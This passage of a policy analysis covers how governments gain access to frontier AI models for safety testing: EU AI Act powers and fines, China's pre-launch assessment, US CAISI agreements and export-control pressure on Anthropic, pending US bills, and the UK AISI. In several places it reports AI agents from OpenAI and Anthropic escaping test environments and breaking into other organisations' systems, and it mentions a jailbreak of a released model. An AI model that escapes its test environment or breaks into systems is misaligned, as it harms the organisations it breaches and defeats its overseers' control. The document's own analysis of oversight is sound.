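It is less clear whether "access to model weights" allows the Commission to take a copy away. A provider could argue that letting officials work with the weights on the company's own servers is enough. The Regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would probably have to explain why it needed a copy. The text therefore gives the Commission a firm basis for white-box testing but a weaker one for government-hosted evaluation.

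The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, including how fast the model must respond. Slow responses could ruin a test even if no one formally refused access. In the British and American test of Kimi K3, one agent run had a cap of 100 million tokens. Writing all of them at 50 tokens a second would take about 23 days.

Under another clause, the Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could record what officials do with the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This protects the test questions, but the provider loses its easiest check on the officials, and investigators would have fewer records if something leaked. The Regulation sets out no method for proving that logging is off.

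The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, directly from the scientific panel, or through procurement. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Because it only has to consider these factors, a recent contract with a developer doesn't automatically rule an expert out, whereas a stricter rule might leave few candidates.

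Experts must also declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert who doesn't meet the independence or security requirements.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement). The Commission therefore could not use these measures against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule.

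A provider might challenge this power in court. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to fines, and keeping a product off the market seems to go beyond procedure. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that interim measures only allow it to act sooner.

Ordinary cases move more slowly. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It has five years from the end of the conduct in question to impose the fine. Each investigative step, including a request for access to a model, restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

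The provider's right to defend itself could also expose the tests. If the Commission used a set of 400 secret questions to accuse a company of hiding a model's ability to help make a virus, the company would want to see the questions to dispute the result. Under the Regulation, a limited number of outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file if they don't share its contents with their client. The Commission can withhold its own confidential information and internal documents, but it can also disclose what it needs to prove its case. It may therefore sometimes have to choose between winning a case and keeping a test secret enough to use again.

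### How large the fine can be

If T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the highest possible fine is

max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal when T = €15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover above that point and €15 million below it. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to 0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

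Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If the larger company doubled its turnover to €80 billion in the current year, the same €1.2 billion fine would be only 1.5% of it. Only a company with a turnover above $100 billion could face the $3 billion fine needed to deter the weakened-model fraud in the earlier example.

It's also unclear what a long refusal would cost. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other fields of EU law build up each day a company fails to obey, but it sets no daily rate. The Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted, so delay should at least increase the fine.

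Withdrawing a model from the market could cost a developer more than any fine. Suppose the company with €40 billion in turnover makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, and all of those sales depend on one model. Two months without that model would cost it about €1.7 billion in sales. A large developer that refuses an access request may therefore have more to fear from Article 93 and interim measures than from Article 101.

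### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

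Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and only a formal decision compels it to reply. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission makes the same distinction under the AI Act. Some coverage nevertheless described the letters as orders. For example, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the EU is "ordering" leading laboratories to describe their security.

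Articles 91 and 101 don't draw that distinction. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. A company that ignored a simple request would be taking a considerable risk, but until the Commission or a court settles whether such requests are binding, it's safer to describe the August letters only as formal.

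The Commission then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public (Foo, Reuters, 2026). In October, Euronews called the case the first enforcement test of the EU's rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

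Accounts differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents. Euronews linked the requests it reported in October to them. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the earlier letters had asked about outside testing and the monitoring of released models. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission sent specific questions about the incidents only on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

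Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although the companies have to report them. She said the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This seriously limits Article 91, since a provider can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. An evaluation under Article 92 could reveal what the provider missed, at least for behaviour that testers can reproduce.

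In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. According to the same article, a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent them requests for information and was assessing the replies. There was still no public record of a compulsory evaluation or a fine, so nobody outside the Commission and the companies can say how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights or how soon testers would start.

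### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Act's wording makes it doubtful that the Commission can evaluate models before their release, although Stan (2026) described it as able to do so in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act applies to providers placing general-purpose models on the EU market, under the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 92 allows tests of a "general-purpose AI model", but the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, Article 92 therefore doesn't cover unreleased prototypes.

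A Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Several legal experts disagree.

The Act's research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes by accident doesn't fit that definition well, so this limit on the exemption may not help the Commission.

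A stronger argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU, so the Commission can examine how well they assess and control risk. A model's escape during internal research may be evidence that they do this badly. People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a similar argument. This argument would justify questions under Article 91, and perhaps a fine, but it wouldn't clearly give officials access to the unreleased model.

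Other parts of the law apply before release. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the interim measures in Regulation 2026/1755 include preventing a model from reaching the market. It would be odd if the Commission could block a model's launch but not examine the model. Still, an implementing regulation like this one can't widen the scope of the law it implements, so it suggests how the Commission reads the Act but doesn't prove that the reading is correct.

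For now, the EU has a strong power to test models that are already on its market, but its power to test them earlier is disputed, so a pre-deployment evaluation will usually need the provider's cooperation. A company that used a powerful model only in its own laboratories, or released it only outside the EU, would have a good argument that Article 92 didn't apply.

### What the AI Office is able to test

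The right to inspect models is of little use without staff able to inspect them. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. UK AISI has more technical staff than the safety unit but has no law to enforce.

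More than 30 companies received letters in August, so the safety unit had little more than one person per company, not counting the new recruits. Reading the replies could take the unit some time. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Hiring is difficult partly because of the Commission's rules. Its staff must be EU citizens, and it faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. One researcher quoted in the article called the pool of European AI talent very small. The scientific panel adds expertise, as does the Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who also supports model testing. But panel members can't replace a permanent team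 that runs tests every week.

The Office has therefore turned to contractors, who don't face the citizenship rule. It offered €9 million for work on systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots, five of which cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. For each of these five, contractors help officials work out how harm could occur and where to set thresholds, and they build evaluation tools private to the Commission.

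FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The work will last three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. FAR.AI's partners include the Centre for the Governance of AI and SecureBio (2026), which is building the biological tests and had an earlier contract with CAISI. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* that it would work on the sociotechnical risks.

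Divided equally, the €9 million would give each lot €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years. That could pay for a good set of test questions and some expert time, but it would cover little of the cost of large human trials or repeated agent tests on every new frontier model. The contracts also don't determine who would run a compulsory evaluation, because outsiders need a separate appointment under Article 92 to test a model on the Commission's behalf.

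The Office is probably best prepared for cyber tests, given its staff's background and the support it gets from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Office's contractors should also be able to supply question-based biological tests. Its ability to do deeper work on weapons is harder to judge, because the EU has no weapons laboratories of its own and a test built on classified knowledge would depend on member states being willing to share it.

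### China's assessment before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, including ordinary public chatbots. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a frontier model for its own use without triggering the assessment.

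The algorithm filing comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of launch, a provider submits a self-assessment and details such as its name, the type of service and the kind of algorithm. The CAC added a more demanding filing for generative AI, which companies complete through its local offices before offering a new service to the public.

The assessment for that filing follows TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The document later became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. In a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more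 than 5% of a sample it should answer. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% must pass.

The provider can run these tests itself or hire a third party, and it submits the report with its filing. The provider therefore controls both the questions and the grading, but the state also does some testing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were putting large batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

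Most of the 31 risks concern content, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringements of other people's rights. The document also tells providers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it does not set a number of questions or a pass mark for these dangers.

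The method would suit them badly in any case. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive answers, but it would be alarming for working instructions to make a nerve agent. The tests also measure the finished product with its refusals in place, so a highly capable model that refuses reliably would pass, even if fine-tuning could later remove its refusals.

China's closest equivalent to the EU's power of access is Article 19 of the Interim Measures. When regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and give "necessary" technical and data support. The wording is broad, possibly enough for officials to ask for a dangerous-capability test. But the article doesn't mention model weights or specify how deep the access can go, and it has no detailed rules like the EU's on logging, outside experts and the provider's right to reply.

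## Access by agreement: the United States and the United Kingdom

American and British officials test frontier models with the developers' consent. Neither country has an equivalent of Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, under which a company that refuses access can be fined. In June 2026, however, the US government used export law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of its two newest models, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. Developers that negotiate with the US government about testing now know that it can do this.

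### What CAISI's agreements allow

CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. Under the 2024 agreements, NIST is to get access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's arrangements also let developers supply models with reduced safeguards, and testing can take place in classified settings, with staff from other agencies able to take part.

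CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so classified testing fills a gap. Staff from the NSA or the Department of Defense can, for example, contribute their knowledge of how military networks are defended, which makes a cyber test more realistic. Their involvement also means that more people handle the model with reduced safeguards, the version spies would most want to obtain.

A developer that declines to take part breaks no law. CAISI could still open an account and test the public version, but it would lose the chance to find problems before release and would have to work around the model's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service says the earlier agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

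CAISI's own position is also weak, because Congress has never formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft of that act in June 2026. It would have authorised CAISI and allowed it $100 million a year for three years, about ten times its reported budget for 2026. Under the draft, CAISI would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress. The money would pay for more tests, but none of those tasks would oblige a reluctant developer to hand over a model.

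### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 creates a second route to government testing, which covers only cyberattack. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, lead the work and consult NIST, CAISI's parent body, among others.

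The order gave these agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

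The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, so the public may wait longer. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 September 2026, officials could have it from 2 August, which would give them 21 business days. That is one more than Charnock and colleagues proposed for their shallowest level of access. The order sets no minimum period. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day window, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

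Developers that take part are supposed to get protection for their secrets, including safeguards against insider leaks and limits on how the government uses the model. The order leaves the details to a later framework. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for new models. But this clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. It therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from turning to export law ten days later.

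### The objection to the NSA's role

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, nobody outside this small group of security officials can notice it. In the order, "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. The Federation reads it as both, and the lawyers writing on Mondaq also say the director makes the final decision on individual models.

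If the benchmark wrongly places a model below the threshold, the model is never reviewed, and because the benchmark is secret, outside researchers can't point out what it missed. The opposite mistake is less harmful because the developer can, on paper, decline to share the model. The government needs some secrecy to stop developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, but it could reveal its general method without revealing the questions.

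The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, while government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal would bring in people able to find technical errors, but it would do less to make evaluation independent of the state, because the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

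Another reason to want a second opinion is that the NSA would be judging models it may also want to use. It reportedly has access to Claude Mythos for its own work. This conflict of interest could tempt the agency to restrict a capable model to trusted partners for longer than the risk requires, or to approve a model too readily because it relies on the supplier. Neither is known to have happened, but both would be hard to detect if the review were entirely secret.

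### The unpublished framework

The White House shared a draft of the voluntary framework with the leading laboratories in July, according to a report by The Information described in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An official confirmed to CBS News that the White House had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and invited industry partners to a meeting to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

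CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and no later account describes a public text. In October the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The government may need to classify the benchmark, but it doesn't need to classify the rules for protecting a developer's weights, the procedure for disputing a result or the qualifications of a trusted partner. While these stay secret, a company considering whether to join can't check the government's account of how the arrangement works, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competing developers alike.

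### How Anthropic came to withdraw two models

The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The episode began when a researcher at Amazon, rather than a government evaluator, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the jailbreak. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

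The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had banned only access by foreign nationals, but officials could probably have foreseen that Anthropic would comply by shutting the models down worldwide.

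*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic said a tester had used a narrow jailbreak to find a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. A published state evaluation could have helped settle the disagreement, but none appeared, so outsiders can't judge which side was right.

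White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could promise this. After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department allowed about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter dated 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

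Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, but Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments. He announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is notable because the government's own order, four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any power to require approval.

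### The legal authority

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without public notice, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

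The legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, not its weights. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot counts as a release. In a 2016 rule, the department said that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works.

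The department's earlier practice also suggests that export controls do not cover remote access. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if the department could already control such access.

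Even if remote use is an export, § 744.22 is an odd basis for such a broad order. The rule concerns particular countries and military-intelligence uses, but the letter applied equally to Russian intelligence officers and to civilians in allied countries such as Canada. Commerce didn't explain which military uses concerned it.

The government has some arguments. A foreign competitor could question a model millions of times and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access alone can give away part of the technology. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might count as controlled "technology" if they contain information needed to develop a cyberweapon, although the letter named whole models rather than particular answers. He called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later analyses,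 which work from the letter's text, are more doubtful and deserve more weight.

A court may never decide the point. Legion LegalTech, a software firm whose developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to rule on, and no judgment has been reported. Commerce could therefore send another company the same kind of letter, and that company would have to decide within hours whether to obey or risk breaking export law. The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest that Commerce could take a more orderly approach by publishing a control with technical thresholds that applied to every developer.

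### How voluntary American testing is

Developers share models with CAISI or the NSA voluntarily and face no legal penalty for declining. It is less clear whether they can release a powerful model against the government's wishes. On the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations that the White House had vetted. The company hadn't planned to limit the release and did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a leaked memo that this was not OpenAI's preferred method.

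*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and compares the administration's current approach to a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing a model. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's AI policy before accepting a job at OpenAI, said in June that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". His new employer had an interest in the matter, but he also knew the administration well.

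"Approval in effect" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, but it less clearly describes every release since then. Hashim and colleagues make the point in passing and cite no new case, and OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step. Anthropic got into trouble for refusing to withdraw a model after a reported jailbreak, not for refusing to let officials test it. No public record shows the government punishing a company just for declining an evaluation.

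A company's lawyers would still advise it to cooperate. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a month from a model. An 18-day shutdown would cost it about $300 million. The draft Great American AI Act proposed penalties of up to $1 million a day, or at most $18 million for a single violation over the same 18 days. The threat of another export letter could therefore discourage refusal more than an explicit fine would, even though no statute connects the letter to testing.

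This kind of pressure produces access, but unlike enforcement under the EU's AI Act, it has no published procedure or limit on the penalty. American developers can't know in advance which findings would lead officials to block a release. The pressure is also uneven, since the administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

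### Who would test and who could block under the pending bills

Congress has several proposals for replacing this improvised system. None had become law by early December 2026. The table compares four of them.

| Bill | Who tests | When and for how long | Who can block a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal or public deployment; no fixed period reported | The Commerce Secretary, who also gets emergency powers | Discussion draft |
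| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release; no fixed period reported | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, which must approve each release | Proposed in the Senate by Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organisations, which review companies' practices | No fixed test before release reported | The Commerce Secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In House committee since July; revised outline published in November |
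| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Before first release and after major changes; 30 days, with a possible 30 more | In general, the government, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | Introduced on 10 November; in House committees |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the nuclear model of resident inspectors. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November that includes civil penalties and emergency powers for cases of serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

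Because the draft covers internal use, evaluators could examine a model before the developer's own staff started using it. The draft would cover models like the unreleased one involved in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which the EU may have no power to test. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer increases its models' abilities and require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

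The draft's main weakness is delay. Its emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, government evaluators might not start regular work until September 2028.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would instead give the testing to the NSA. Under their American AI Security Act, the tests would cover whether models can help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk. The bill would also require developers to disclose information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

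His bill lets the developer release the model if the government doesn't finish its review in time, which gives the NSA a strong reason to work quickly. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through by default. With the extension, testers would have 60 days, or about 42 working days, far longer than UK AISI had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result would still rest with one secretive agency, so the Federation of American Scientists' objection would apply more strongly than it does to the voluntary order.

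The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both have private assessors do the testing. MONITOR is stricter because a developer would need permission for each release. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill as introduced would create an under secretary of commerce to license the assessors and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work in an emergency. Violating such an order would carry civil or criminal penalties.

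FRONTIER has also lost some of its bipartisan support. Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill with Trahan, a Democrat, on 23 July and hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws. The original would have stopped states from adding new obligations in several areas. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by 4 December, although the two were still talking.

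Lawmakers disagree about who should have the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill wouldn't clearly have covered the OpenAI break-in that preceded it by days, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains.

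Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Requiring a judge's approval would be a check on letters like the one Anthropic received in June. But the thresholds could leave the government unable to suspend a model in uncertain cases, where testing matters most, because evaluators can seldom predict how many people a newly discovered ability would hurt.

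The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed must start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A law that compels testing is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless he changes his mind or many Republicans break with him.

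### Private audits under the White House Accord and state law

The administration has backed private auditing. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding". MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff told a technology summit in October that moral authority was not enough, given the profits at stake and the pressure to keep up with competitors.

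A White House task force, the SI Force, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline makes the commitment easier to check, but there is no known legal penalty for missing it. The requirement also doesn't determine how much access auditors get, or solve the problem Brundage and colleagues describe, that auditors have to please the companies that pay them.

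States, unlike the accord, can impose legal duties. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. As passed, it also required them to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to hire any. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires an annual third-party audit. The audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, so a developer whose published rules require very little could still get a good report. It also doesn't give state officials a model to test.

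The SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills would all leave stricter state laws in force, so a developer could eventually face federal testing and an Illinois audit in the same year. The two would overlap less than they appear to, because the federal evaluators would look for dangerous abilities while the auditors would mostly read records.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it powers over AI developers. It can make agreements with them, test anything on public sale, publish what it finds and advise ministers, but it can't demand a model, set a minimum testing period, fine a company that refuses or delay a release.

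The institute has nevertheless done more testing than any other state body whose record is public. Developers get skilled testing for free, and they may also hope that cooperation will make legislation seem unnecessary. The institute's experience is the best evidence that voluntary access can work, although it can't show how developers would behave if they expected a damaging result.

The arrangement also depends on the US government, because most frontier developers are American. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June applied to all foreign nationals and non-US organisations. As worded, it covered UK AISI's staff, and the exemptions granted two weeks later went to American organisations and Anthropic's employees. The British institute could therefore lose access to a model even when the developer wanted to provide it.

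A British law couldn't fully solve this problem, since Parliament can't order the US government to grant an export licence. It could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, as the EU does for its own much larger market. A developer might accept that condition or launch later in Britain than elsewhere. Google DeepMind would find it harder to stay out of the British market because its headquarters are in London.

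The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he intended to make their voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not introduced such a bill by September 2026. In the House of Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes has proposed a bill to create a separate AI authority, but bills from individual peers rarely become law without government support.

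Kyle's plan would have changed the institute's work as well as its powers. At present, developers can discuss a model's faults with the institute's staff without worrying that it will fine them. If the institute could punish companies, their lawyers would want to check what engineers told it. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the institute the right of access to models and a different body the power to fine. Companies would then still have some reason to talk to the institute openly.

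## Secrecy laws and penalties that bind evaluators

An American official who leaks a developer's trade secrets faces up to a year in prison under the main law written for officials, while anyone who steals trade secrets for a competitor, official or not, faces up to ten years. For most leaks of commercial secrets, the law doesn't punish officials much more heavily than private evaluators, though the case for legal deterrence rests partly on the idea that it does. Officials can, however, go to prison for some leaks that would only get a private employee fired and sued.

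### Offences in the United States

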